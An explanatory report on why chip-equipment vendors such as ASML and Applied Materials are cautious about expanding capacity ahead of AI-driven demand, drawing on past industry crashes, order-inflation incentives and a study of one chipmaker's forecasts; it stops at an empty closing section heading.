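# Why chip-tool makers hesitate to expand capacity ahead of demand, and what would make them build

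## What chip-tool makers sell and why their orders swing so widely

Chip-tool makers build the machines that chip factories use to turn wafers, thin discs of silicon, into working chips. They sell to a small group of chipmakers, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron and Intel in the United States. The industry has a long history of booms and crashes, and tool makers tend to add capacity only after their customers have committed to buy. That habit now matters well outside the industry because training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a chipmaker that wants to make many more of them will eventually need more machines. How quickly it can get them depends partly on decisions tool makers made years earlier.

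### From the AI developer down to the parts supplier

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely buy anything from chip-tool makers, or vendors. They typically rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy processors from chip designers such as Nvidia. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays a foundry, a chipmaker that manufactures other companies' designs. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is usually TSMC. The supply chain for memory chips is shorter because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design the chips they make.

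Chipmakers buy tools from the vendors, and the vendors buy lenses, lasers, pumps and thousands of other items from parts suppliers. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the Dutch company relies on about 900 suppliers for the parts of its products, and roughly 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside. So when an AI developer wants twice as many chips, that demand has to pass through four or five purchasing departments before it reaches the suppliers that polish the mirrors.

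A chip is a stack of patterned layers, each made by roughly the same sequence of steps. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating. Other machines develop the pattern, etch away unwanted material, sometimes fire ions into the silicon, and strip off the remaining coating. Turning a blank wafer into chips involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

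The five largest vendors each supply tools for part of this loop, with some overlap. ASML makes lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, sell deposition and etching tools, and Applied also sells the ion machines. Tokyo Electron leads in equipment that coats and develops wafers, and also competes in deposition and etching. KLA makes the instruments that inspect wafers between steps. Most of these companies face rivals, but ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It recorded sales of just 48 of them in 2025.

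SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, defines wafer fab equipment as wafer-processing tools and some supporting factory equipment. It expects this category to make up about 87% of chip-equipment sales in 2026, with machines for testing and packaging finished chips making up the rest.

### The path of a tool from forecast to factory floor

A sale starts with a forecast, or soft order, in which the chipmaker tells the vendor how many tools it expects to want over the next few years. The chipmaker can change or withdraw the forecast without penalty, which is one reason customers inflate their forecasts when supply is tight. The chipmaker later places a firm order, a binding purchase order that often comes with a down payment. If it cancels, it loses some or all of that payment. Even firm orders can change, and ASML lists cancelled, reduced and delayed orders among its business risks.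 It reports that some customers have already changed the timing of theirs.

The vendor then gathers the parts, assembles the machine in a cleanroom and tests it. It has to order some of those parts long before assembly begins. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) described shortages of specialised components spreading through the vendors' supply chain. Few customers sign firm orders 40 months ahead, although by October 2026 some ASML customers were eager to place orders stretching to 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). For the parts with the longest waits, a vendor therefore usually has to choose between buying on a forecast and delivering late.

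Work remains after a tool ships. ASML sometimes sends a machine out early and does part of the final testing at the customer's site, in which case it typically counts the revenue only once the customer has formally accepted the tool. The customer also needs a finished cleanroom to put it in. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* cites cleanroom readiness as one reason ASML's 2026 shipments would fall mostly in the second half of the year. It also notes that most of the orders ASML took in the last quarter of 2025 were for 2027. With installation and the months a wafer spends in production, an order from late 2025 might not yield a chip until 2028.

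### Capacity, backlog and the book-to-bill ratio

Vendor capacity is the number of tools a vendor can build in a year. Floor space may be the easy part of expanding it. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ASML's executives planned to build about 30% more of the company's key machines each year for two years, with no new cleanrooms.

Parts and skilled workers are harder to add. ASML says that the production capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, its only source of lenses and mirrors, limits the number of lithography systems it can make. The most useful evidence on workers comes from makers of machine tools, the powered machines that cut and form metal. That industry is older and has a very similar ordering problem. *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (Anderson, Fine and colleagues, 1995) drew on several years of fieldwork there and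 found that a firm's capacity depended mainly on the size and experience of its workforce. The paper's model assumes that a new employee takes at least five years to train and is half as productive as a trained one in the meantime. Skilled workers who lost their jobs in a slump typically went to other industries before the recovery, so a vendor that cuts staff in a bad year may not get them back.

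Backlog is the stock of firm orders that a vendor has not yet delivered. ASML's was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, somewhat more than its sales for the year (€32.7 billion). A backlog lets a factory keep running for a while after new orders stop. American machine-tool builders once let theirs grow for this reason, but according to Anderson and colleagues, the strategy backfired in the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign competitors offered faster delivery and took their customers. A vendor with no competitor can let its backlog grow at much less risk.

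The book-to-bill ratio is the value of the orders a vendor receives in a period divided by the amount it bills in that period. The vendor's backlog grows when the ratio is above one and shrinks when it is below. ASML booked €13.2 billion of orders against €9.7 billion of sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML reports €32.7bn sales, €9.6bn net income for 2025*. The ratio was therefore roughly 1.36, though the sales figure includes service work on machines already in the field.

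The ratio is an early but volatile signal. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML's bookings that quarter were 2.4 times those of the previous quarter. It also notes that ASML does not disclose delivery dates for its orders, so outsiders cannot tell from the bookings when the tools are due. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the two companies were considering ordering tools earlier than usual because delivery times for some had as much as doubled. Ordering earlier raises the ratio even if neither company ultimately buys more machines.

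### Why tool orders swing more than chip sales

Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 tools, replaces 10 of them each year as they wear out, and needs tools in proportion to the chips it makes. The number of tools it orders each year then depends on how fast its output is growing.

| Change in chip output | Tools for replacement | Tools for growth | Tools ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
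| +30% | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A chipmaker with 100 tools, 10 of them worn out, needs to order 20 to grow by 10%. If it decides not to grow, it orders only the 10 replacements, and the vendor's sales to it fall by half even though the chipmaker's own sales haven't fallen. If its output were to shrink by 10%, it could leave the worn-out tools unreplaced and order nothing.

A chipmaker's annual tool orders equal N × (r + g), where N is the number of tools it owns, r the share it replaces each year and g the growth of its output. Chip sales follow the number of tools in use, while tool orders follow how fast that number grows, which varies much more. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Anderson and colleagues make the same calculation for machine tools: with 10% replacement, a customer that goes from no growth to 5% growth raises its orders by 50%, ten times the change in its own business.

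Ten is one divided by the replacement rate, so the longer tools last, the larger the swings. If our chipmaker replaced only 2 tools a year, a halt in growth would cut its order from 12 to 2. Lithography machines may be closer to this case than to the first, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

Real chipmakers don't fit this pattern exactly. They buy machines for each new generation of chips well before their existing ones wear out, which steadies orders somewhat, and they often resell the old machines. They can also get more chips from each tool. ASML's NXE:3800E, a recent EUV model, processes 37% more wafers an hour than its predecessor, and the company sells upgrades for installed machines. Growth in chip output therefore doesn't always require a proportional increase in new tools.

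Still, US machine-tool orders have shown the basic pattern. They could change by more than 50% from one year to the next while the whole economy's growth varied by two or three percentage points. Kallenberg and Fine (1996), in *Analysis and Business Cycles in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, found that the gap between peak and trough orders often exceeded average sales. Anderson and colleagues also fed actual US manufacturing output for 1960 to 1992 into a simple simulation of one customer and one machine builder, and it produced swings of roughly the right size and timing. They had not tuned the model to fit, and it left out cancelled orders. Their paper is a working draft about metal-cutting, and the simulation matches only the general shape of the swings, but it suggests that such swings can happen without panic or folly.

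Recent figures suggest that chip-tool sales can track chip sales only loosely. The chip market grew by more than 20% in 2025, yet ASML sold a quarter fewer of its older deep-ultraviolet machines than in 2024 (279 against 374). This is partly because chip revenue can rise on higher prices, which require no new tools. Forecasts also change considerably. At the end of 2025, SEMI expected wafer fab equipment sales to grow by 9% in 2026, but in July 2026 it expected 23%.

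Delivery delays add to the swings because a supplier that must start production long in advance responds to the demand it expects later. *The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amplifies any surge in demand that builds before it fades. Shortages also add to the swings, since customers who fear rationing order more tools than they need and cut back once supply eases. ASML cannot count on one customer's good year to offset another's bad one, because it made 38% of its 2025 sales to two companies.

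A vendor can do little about these swings alone. In Anderson and colleagues' simulations, a machine builder that changed its own forecasting rule barely reduced the volatility of its production, though a longer view did help it keep skilled workers. Customers had far more influence, because they passed much less of their own volatility up the supply chain when they planned their purchases over a longer horizon.

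### A takeoff-scale surge

AI could push this arithmetic far beyond its usual range. If AI systems speed up their own development, better AI could raise demand for chips, and more chips could produce better AI. A takeoff-scale surge is a rise in AI chip demand, driven by this feedback loop, that would require tool output to at least double every year. Doubling every year would multiply output by four in two years, compared with about 1.7 at the 30% annual growth ASML was planning in mid-2026.

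The chipmaker in the earlier example has 100 tools, grows at 10% and orders 20 tools a year. If its orders doubled to 40, then 80, then 160, its fleet would grow by 26%, 48% and 68% in those three years and reach about 345 tools. If growth then stopped, the chipmaker would need only about 34 tools a year for replacement at the old rate, while the vendor could build 160. Nearly four-fifths of the vendor's capacity would be idle, even though the world would be making more chips than ever. Even 34 is a high estimate, because most of the fleet would be less than three years old.

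ASML lists a milder version of this among its own risks. If demand falls short of the capacity that it and its suppliers have added, they face higher costs and possible losses on the investment, and ASML would find it difficult to cut its costs quickly enough in a downturn. If a vendor holds back and demand does surge, much of the harm falls on chipmakers that cannot expand and AI developers that cannot get chips. Those companies therefore have good reason to want vendors to build early. Without some kind of guarantee, though, vendors and their parts suppliers would bear most of the loss if they built the capacity and the demand did not come.

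## Sizing the downside from past crashes

A vendor's board can roughly estimate that loss from earlier slumps. Sales of chip-making equipment have fallen by around 60% twice since 2000, in 2001–02 and in 2008–09. They also dipped in 2019 and 2023, when demand for memory chips was weak, but so slightly that ASML kept growing.

The industry totals below come from SEMI. The vendors' dollar figures for 2007 and 2009 cover equipment sales by calendar year, so they don't exactly match the companies' annual reports.

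| Downturn | Who | Sales before | Sales in the downturn | Change | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–03 | Industry | $47.7bn (2000) | $19.7bn (2002) | −59% | Sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2017 |
| | Applied Materials | $9.56bn (2000) | $4.48bn (2003) | −53% | $149m loss in 2003; staff down from 19,220 to 12,050 |
| | ASML | €2.67bn (2000) | €1.54bn (2003) | −42% | €847m of losses in three years; staff down from 6,628 to 5,059; sales above their 2000 level by 2006 |
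| 2008–09 | Industry | about $42.8bn (2007) | $15.9bn (2009) | −63% | Sales rose 148% in 2010, to about 8% below their 2007 level |
| | Applied Materials | $8.5bn (2007) | $3.6bn (2009) | −58% | $443m loss in nine months; plans to cut at least 3,100 jobs |
| | Tokyo Electron | $6.3bn (2007) | $2.3bn (2009) | −63% | Sales still just below their 2007 level in 2011 |
| | ASML | $5.1bn (2007) | $2.3bn (2009) | −56% | Sales of $7.9bn in 2011 |
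| 2019 | Industry | $64.5bn (2018) | $59.8bn | −7% | SEMI's mid-year forecast was about −18% |
| | ASML | €10.9bn (2018) | €11.8bn | +8% | No fall in annual sales |
| 2023 | Industry | $107.6bn (2022) | $106.3bn | −1% | SEMI's mid-year forecast was about −19% |
| | ASML | about €21bn (2022) | about €28bn | about +30% | No fall in annual sales |

### The crash of 2001

Equipment sales fell 41% in 2001, according to SEMI figures in Semiconductor Digest (2002), and another 30% in 2002. They rose 12% in 2003 (Semiconductor Digest, 2004) but remained at less than half their peak. Sales did not exceed their 2000 level until 2017 (SEMI, 2017). These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the recovery took longer in real terms.

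Applied Materials' *10-K* (2003), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports that sales jumped 88% in fiscal 2000 and that the company expanded its factories for the further growth it expected. For the next three years it had too little business to cover the overheads of those factories. New orders fell from $2.43 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2001 to $1.35 billion in the second. Sales fell more slowly because Applied still had a large backlog to work through, but by the fourth quarter it was losing money.

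Applied's capital spending peaked after its orders did, rising from $383 million in fiscal 2000 to $711 million in fiscal 2001. ASML's spending on property and equipment followed the same pattern, rising from €181 million in 2000 to €313 million in 2001, according to its *Form 20-F* for 2003. Presumably both companies had committed much of this money while orders were still rising. A vendor that decides to expand near the top of a boom can easily end up paying for the expansion during the slump.

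Applied's quarterly orders seemed to recover in mid-2002, reaching $1.78 billion, but fell back below $1 billion in early 2003. Its workforce shrank by about 3,100 in the first two years of the crash and by another 4,000 in the third, when the company also moved out of about two million square feet of buildings. Restructuring and write-downs of buildings and equipment cost it $660 million over the three years, half for job cuts.

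Even so, Applied made about $628 million over the crash as a whole, as its profits in fiscal 2001 and 2002 outweighed its loss in 2003. ASML lost €847 million over three years, more than twice its profit in 2000.

Most of the difference arose in 2001. ASML sold 197 machines that year, down from 455 the year before, yet its cost of sales hardly moved (€1.56 billion against €1.57 billion). That left a gross profit of €31 million, or 2% of sales. Inventory was a large part of the problem. In July ASML (2001) disclosed that customers had delayed or cancelled orders so suddenly that it was holding substantial excess stock, particularly of older designs. Later in the year ASML announced 1,400 job cuts and a charge of €370–430 million, depending mainly on how much of the stock became obsolete. At most €128 million of that charge would be cash, so most of it was money ASML had already spent on parts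 and machines that customers no longer wanted.

In December 2002 ASML announced a further 1,450 job cuts and decided to sell or close loss-making American businesses (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). One made machines that coat and develop wafers, and another made equipment for heating them. The businesses ASML was leaving account for about a quarter of its three-year loss of €847 million, so building too many lithography machines explains at most part of it.

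### 2009 and the cost of cutting too deep

The second crash was faster. Equipment sales fell 31% in 2008 and then, according to Evertiq's *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009* (2010), another 46% in 2009. That left them at their lowest level since 1994.

Applied Materials responded in November 2008 with a plan to cut about 1,800 jobs, 12% of its workforce (Applied Materials, 2008). A year later, it announced that it would cut another 1,300 to 1,500 jobs over the following 18 months. In the same announcement, it forecast sales growth of more than 30% for the coming year (Applied Materials, 2009).

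That forecast was in line with what others expected. Circuits Assembly (2009) reported that SEMI expected industry sales to grow by 53% in 2010, to $24.5 billion. SEMI (2011) found that they actually grew by a record 148%, to $39.5 billion. Applied had announced its second round of cuts just before this rise in demand.

It's hard to say how much this cost the company. Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q* for the summer of 2010 shows a profit of $470 million over nine months, after a loss of $443 million in the same months a year earlier, so the cuts clearly didn't stop it from benefiting from the rebound. It expected the second round to cost at most $125 million and, together with other measures, to save $450 million a year, so the cuts would pay for themselves within months. But a vendor's accounts don't include the sales it misses because it has too few trained people, which makes layoffs look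 cheaper than they are. Anderson and colleagues' fieldwork on machine tools, where laid-off workers rarely came back, suggests that this hidden cost can be large.

ASML's experience after 2001 suggests the opposite. It cut about a quarter of its staff but very little of its research, spending €306 million before subsidies in 2003, compared with €327 million in 2000. At the end of 2002 it was smaller than its Japanese rival Nikon, but by 2007 its equipment sales were more than twice Nikon's. Many factors contributed, but a vendor can evidently make deep job cuts without losing its market if it protects the work on its next machines.

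The Covid boom gives clearer evidence of what happens when capacity falls short. At the boom's peak, ASML could meet only about half of the demand for its machines, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). It could not catch up quickly. In March 2022 its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that capacity had to rise by well over 50%. *ASML is the Next Bottle Neck in Chip Manufacturing* (TheLostSwede) relayed his explanation that, to supply the lenses, Zeiss would have to build a cleanroom, then order manufacturing equipment and hire people, and each lens would then take more than a year to make.

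### Two downturns that barely happened

People who joined the industry after 2010 have not seen a crash on this scale. Equipment sales fell 7% in 2019 (SEMI, 2020) and 1.3% in 2023 (SEMI, 2024).

SEMI expected both falls to be much worse than they were. In mid-2019, SEMI (2019) forecasts implied sales of about $53 billion for the year, but the industry sold $59.8 billion. In July 2023, SEMI (2023) forecast $87.4 billion, but sales reached $106.3 billion. SEMI's forecast for 2010 was also far too low. These three forecasts were all made in or just after a slump, so they don't show that forecasters are too pessimistic in general. Forecasters tend not to be pessimistic at the top of a boom, when a vendor has to decide whether to build.

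Another reason equipment sales barely fell in 2023 is that growth in China offset a decline elsewhere. Sales to China rose 29% to $36.6 billion, while sales to South Korea fell 7% as memory-chip makers ran down their stocks, according to The Star's *Global semiconductor manufacturing equipment sales dip to US$106.3bil in 2023* (2024). Excluding China, the industry's sales fell by about 12%. That is still mild compared with 2001 or 2009, but a vendor that sold little in China had a worse year than the industry total suggests.

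### ASML's 2022 expansion plan

ASML's 2022 plan is the best recent test of what happens when a vendor builds ahead of demand and the demand comes late. The company had been aiming for about 70 EUV systems and 375 older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines a year by 2025. In mid-2022, when it expected to ship 55 EUV systems that year, it raised those targets to 90 and 600, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. Wennink explained that the old plan was based on year-old market intelligence and that customers were now sharing their capacity plans into 2024 and 2025, the magazine reported. ASML thus raised its DUV target by 60% largely on the basis of soft orders.

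ASML (2022) made the targets official that November, planning to reach the new capacity in 2025–26 and to be able to build 20 High-NA systems a year by 2027–28. High-NA systems are a newer kind of EUV machine that prints finer patterns, and the target of 90 did not include them. The slides in ASML's *Form 6-K* (2022) show that the company planned to add more than 65,000 square metres of production space and spend roughly an extra €0.5 billion a year for five years. It expected its suppliers to invest about €2 billion in total.

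ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, of which 44 were standard machines and four were High-NA, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report.

| ASML systems per year | Standard EUV | DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier capacity target for 2025 | about 70 | 375 |
| Capacity target of 2022, for 2025–26 | 90 | 600 |
| Sales ASML modelled in 2022 for 2025 | 65–80 | 255–490 |
| Sold in 2024 | 42 | 374 |
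| Sold in 2025 | 44 | 279 |

ASML sold a little less than half as many machines as it had planned to be able to build. Part of that gap was deliberate slack. The slides describe the targets as capacity plans rather than shipment plans, and even in its most optimistic scenario for 2025, ASML expected to sell only 80 standard EUV systems and 490 DUV machines. Still, EUV sales were about a third below the pessimistic scenario, and DUV sales were only slightly above it.

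One reason was that customers already had plenty of machines. When ASML cut its 2025 forecast in October 2024, analysts blamed chip factories that had stocked up on tools during the pandemic and had since learned to use them better, according to Reuters' *ASML's lowered forecast suggests factory overcapacity, not chip doom* (2024).

The miss did ASML very little financial harm. Its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion were within the €30–40 billion range it had given investors in 2022, helped by service work and upgrades, though its gross margin was slightly below target. ASML had estimated that the expansion would add about €0.2 billion a year in depreciation, the yearly share of the cost of new buildings and equipment, which is less than 2% of its 2025 operating profit of €11.3 billion. ASML could clearly afford the idle capacity, even with other costs such as wages and stocks of parts.

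According to *Assertive, aggressive ASML* (Raaijmakers, 2025), ASML asked its suppliers to start producing early for a ramp-up in 2025, but chipmakers' orders did not come and stocks piled up around Eindhoven, its home region. The suppliers had expected their business to grow by 25%. It shrank by 15% instead, although ASML's own sales grew by 16% that year. A supplier that had expanded to meet the forecast was left with about a third of its capacity idle. Some suppliers had new milling machines still in their crates, and a few of the hardest hit had already reorganised twice.

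In July 2025 Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor, said ASML was still preparing for growth in 2026 but could not confirm it (quoted in van Gerven, 2025, *ASML and its suppliers walk a tightrope as growth prospects remain shrouded*). Nine months later AI demand had arrived and the company was rapidly bringing the extra capacity into use. The 2022 plan therefore looks early rather than wrong. If the new space stood empty for two years, it cost ASML perhaps €0.4 billion in depreciation, but it gave the company a head start when orders picked up. A supplier that expanded early but had to lay off its machinists in 2025 benefited much less.

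### Do vendors remember?

People in the industry often explain its caution by its history. The clearest recent example from a vendor comes from Herman Boom, ASML's head of procurement, who told suppliers in October 2025, "We've almost forgotten that the market is cyclical" (Raaijmakers, 2025, *ASML’s Herman Boom urges suppliers to invest more in knowledge and engineering*). The suppliers had just had a terrible year, and Boom was urging them to keep investing.

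Remarks like this are weak evidence about how companies decide. Companies can make them without committing to anything, and it is easier to tell an impatient customer about past crashes than to say that a shortage is good for prices. ASML also promised to prepare for cyclicality in the same announcement that raised its EUV target to 90 machines. The 2001 crash did not stop its executives from planning more capacity than they expected to sell.

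Raaijmakers writes that after 2001 ASML began requiring its suppliers to be financially stable and to earn no more than a quarter of their revenue from it. Nearly all of them came through the 2009 crisis unharmed. ASML then relaxed the rule in the boom years of the 2010s. By 2025 some suppliers depended on ASML, directly or through a partner such as Zeiss, for more than half of their revenue, which left them the most exposed when expected orders did not arrive.

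This is one columnist's account of one region, and he doesn't name the firms. But the rule limited how much ASML could ask of its best suppliers, and a company would hardly accept that limit without a crash in mind. The account also suggests that memories of a crash fade after a decade or so of good years. If so, vendors will be most careful just after a crash, when the risk is low, and will grow less careful as a long boom goes on.

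Past shortages can also give chip-tool makers a reason to expand. Fouquet told shareholders in April 2026 that the greatest threat to ASML's position would be failing to deliver on time, because customers would then look for other suppliers or technologies. He added that ASML had seen this happen before, according to *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck*. The 2021–22 shortage is much more recent than the 2001 crash and may now influence ASML's plans more.

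### What a repeat of 2001 would cost today

Applying the 2001 crash to ASML's latest accounts gives a crude estimate of the downside today. In 2001, ASML's sales fell by 41% while its cost of sales, including write-downs, stayed almost flat. The same shock in 2025 would have cut sales from €32.7 billion to about €19.4 billion while cost of sales stayed at €15.4 billion. After another €6 billion in research and administration costs, ASML would have made an operating loss of about €1.9 billion.

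That would be a dreadful year compared with the €11.3 billion operating profit ASML actually made. It would not threaten the company's survival, because ASML ended 2025 with €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. The estimated operating loss is 10% of sales, compared with 37% in 2001, mainly because ASML now starts from a gross margin of 53% rather than 41%. The estimate covers only one year, but the real crash brought three years of losses.

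Fear of ruin is therefore a poor reason for ASML not to expand. Applied stayed profitable over the worst crash the industry has had, which supports this. Suppliers have a much better case for caution, because they tend to have smaller financial cushions and fewer other customers. Even if a vendor is willing to build, its suppliers may not be, with 2025 in mind.

The mild downturns of 2019 and 2023 further weaken the case for caution, but only for ordinary expansions, because both followed fairly ordinary growth. Equipment sales rose 37% in 2017 and about 14% in 2018 before slipping in 2019. In 2000, the year before the 2001 crash, Applied's sales grew 88% and ASML's grew 76%. Sales grew even faster in 2010, but only back to roughly their 2007 level. A takeoff-scale surge would look far more like 2000 than 2018, and a vendor that had doubled its capacity two or three times could fall much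 further.

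## Judging how much of a customer's forecast to believe

How far a vendor's business falls after a boom depends partly on how much of the demand it built for was real. When deciding whether to expand, a vendor has mostly soft orders to go on, so it needs to estimate what share of them will turn into sales.

### Why customers over-forecast

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so one missing tool can leave many others idle. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) cites an industry estimate that each hour's delay in bringing a chip factory's capacity into use costs more than $100,000. The tools in the study cost about $1.4 million on average, so a 14-hour delay could cost a chipmaker as much as a tool. Most late tools presumably don't hold up a whole factory, but a chipmaker can't always tell in advance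 which ones will.

Cancelling a soft order costs nothing. Suppose a chipmaker will need a tool with probability q. If it needs the tool but hasn't forecast it, the tool arrives late and the chipmaker loses L. If it forecasts the tool and then cancels, it pays a penalty of C. Forecasting is worthwhile when qL > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (C + L). With no penalty, that threshold is zero, so the chipmaker should forecast every tool it might conceivably need.

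Even a substantial penalty for cancelling may do little to change this. If lateness costs a customer $1 million and cancelling costs it $140,000, a tenth of the average tool's price, the customer still benefits from forecasting any tool with more than about a 12% chance of being useful.

This kind of inflation is easy to confuse with an honest change of plan. A chipmaker may postpone a tool because demand for its chips has weakened, or cancel it because its existing machines are working better than expected. It would make these changes even if it owned the vendor. But a chipmaker that never intended to buy can give the same reasons, and the vendor has no way to check them.

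Terwiesch and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by not cooperating, though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

| | Vendor starts work on the forecast | Vendor waits for a firm order |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer forecasts honestly** | Tools arrive on time and few go unsold | Customer gets its tools late |
| **Customer inflates its forecast** | Vendor has parts and tools that nobody wants | Tools arrive late and forecasts are useless |

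Inflating a forecast helps the customer if the vendor believes it and does the customer no harm if the vendor doesn't. Waiting to build protects the vendor from inflated forecasts. A sole supplier also loses fairly little by waiting when the forecast is honest, because the customer has to buy from it anyway. A vendor with rivals may lose the sale by waiting, so the dilemma is sharpest for tools that only one company makes.

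### Phantom orders

Shortages make chipmakers inflate their orders more. Suppose ten chipmakers each need 10 tools, but the vendor can build only 50 and divides them in proportion to orders. If they all order what they need, each gets 5, so any one of them could get more by ordering more than it needs.

| Orders | Share of each order filled | Tools for a chipmaker ordering 10 | Tools for a chipmaker ordering 20 |
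|---|---|---|---|
| All ten order 10 | 50% | 5 | – |
| One orders 20, nine order 10 | 45% | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Nine order 20, one orders 10 | 26% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| All ten order 20 | 25% | – | 5 |

Each chipmaker gets more tools by doubling its order, whatever the others do. When they all double, each still gets 5 tools, but the vendor now has orders for 200 tools from customers that need 100. Chipmakers also have no reason to stop at 20, since one that expects to receive a quarter of its order should ask for 40 to get the 10 it needs.

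*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models identical retailers that place orders before they know how much a manufacturer can supply. If supply falls short, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to their orders. The paper proves that each retailer orders more than it would if supply were unlimited. The retailers have to pay for surplus stock if supply turns out to be plentiful, which limits how much they exaggerate. A chipmaker that can cancel its orders for free doesn't have this limit.

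*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article by the same researchers, calls these exaggerated requests phantom orders. One of its examples is Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet III printer. HP could not meet demand, so it rationed the printer. Orders surged, and HP's managers could not tell how many were real. When HP lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders. The excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

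Phantom orders are dangerous for a vendor that is expanding because they last only as long as the shortage does, and the shortage ends at about the time the new capacity is ready. In the example above, a vendor that expanded from 50 tools to 200 would find that its customers wanted only half of them.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had a similar experience on a larger scale. According to MHL News' *Market Trends*, customers who were tired of waiting ordered the same products from several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its manufacturers buy more parts. Then the customers cancelled the duplicate orders, new orders did not come in, and the backlog disappeared. Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) concludes from a model of this situation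 that the economic downturn was not solely to blame, because Cisco had also misjudged demand.

These cases went badly wrong, so they give little idea of how large the effect usually is. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* measured it in one supply chain with 73 stores and 3,251 products. When supplies ran short upstream, the stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which increased the measured swings in orders by 6% to 19%. That effect is modest, but it might well be larger for chip tools, which take far longer to make than most shop goods.

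If a vendor rations scarce tools according to past purchases, as General Motors did with cars, customers gain nothing by exaggerating how many they need. But this method favours customers that were large before the shortage. In an AI boom, the chipmakers that most need extra tools may be those growing fastest from a small base.

### One chipmaker and 78 vendors

The best evidence on forecasts for chip tools comes from Terwiesch and colleagues. They followed one chipmaker, which they describe as the most important buyer of such equipment in the world, and 78 of its vendors. Their data cover 3,031 orders between September 1999 and July 2001.

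The chipmaker gave its vendors forecasts for two years or more, but it typically placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted delivery. That was less time than the vendors needed to build a tool, so they had to start work on a soft order or deliver late.

Starting early was risky because the chipmaker converted only 53.2% of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest. It also changed delivery dates often, with earlier and later shifts together averaging 3.8 months per order. For one tool, it first asked for delivery at the end of December 2000, then moved the date to mid-September, to mid-August and back to mid-September. The vendor delivered at the end of October.

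The researchers modelled what happened to each order in two stages. The first stage estimates the probability that the chipmaker cancels a soft order:

P(cancel) = e^s / (1 + e^s)

Here s is a weighted sum of the order's characteristics, such as the tool's price and how late the vendor has recently been. This is a logit model, and the weights are coefficients the researchers estimated from the data. The second stage covers only firm orders and estimates how long delivery takes. It models the hazard rate, the chance that a tool still on order arrives at a given moment, so a lower rate means a longer wait. It also accounts for the way one late order can delay the next at the same vendor.

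Vendors delivered an order later when the chipmaker had changed that order's dates, and also when it had changed the dates of other recent orders with the same vendor. In both cases, each extra month of changes reduced the hazard rate, which is the chance that an outstanding order is delivered at a given time, by about 3%.

Recent cancellations had a larger effect, especially in an upturn, which the researchers defined as an industry book-to-bill ratio above one. If the chipmaker's recent cancellation rate with a vendor was 10 percentage points higher, the hazard rate was about 5% lower in a downturn and 25% lower in an upturn. This makes sense, because in an upturn a vendor has other customers for its capacity. The distrust was mutual, as the chipmaker cancelled more orders with vendors that had recently delivered late.

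Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this pattern as tit for tat, with each side punishing the other for its past behaviour. Their results are consistent with that but don't prove it. A vendor struggling with a difficult new tool might deliver late and lose orders without either side punishing the other. Frequent date changes could also delay a tool by disrupting the vendor's schedule. The pattern matters more than the motive to a vendor estimating how many tools it will sell.

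### Problems with the paper's figures

Some of the paper's most quotable numbers are wrong. It reports that a week of past lateness raises the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points, based on a coefficient of 0.190. But this is a logit coefficient, so one extra unit of lateness multiplies the odds of cancellation by e^0.190, or about 1.21. That would raise the average cancellation rate from 46.8% to about 51.5%, an increase of less than 5 points. The unit also appears to be a month, because the paper defines the variable in months. A week's lateness would then add only about 1 point.

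The figures in days are also confusing. The paper states that in an upturn, each additional percentage point of cancellations adds between 19.5 and 91.2 days to delivery, which would make a customer that cancelled 45% of its orders wait years longer than one that cancelled none. The next sentence puts the effect at 1.59 days per point, which is the difference between 19.5 and 91.2 divided by 45. The two larger numbers therefore look like total delays at cancellation rates of zero and 45%. On the same reading, the effect in a downturn is about 0.14 days per point.

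The 53.2% figure for the share of orders that became firm is slightly doubtful too. It implies about 1,612 firm orders, but a check of the model's accuracy lists 1,716 deliveries. If both counts cover the same orders, at least 57% must have become firm.

None of this overturns the main findings, though the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size. The statistical evidence that late delivery is linked to later cancellations is fairly strong (p = 0.002), and the evidence that cancellations matter more in an upturn is moderate (p = 0.021).

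### Working out the discount

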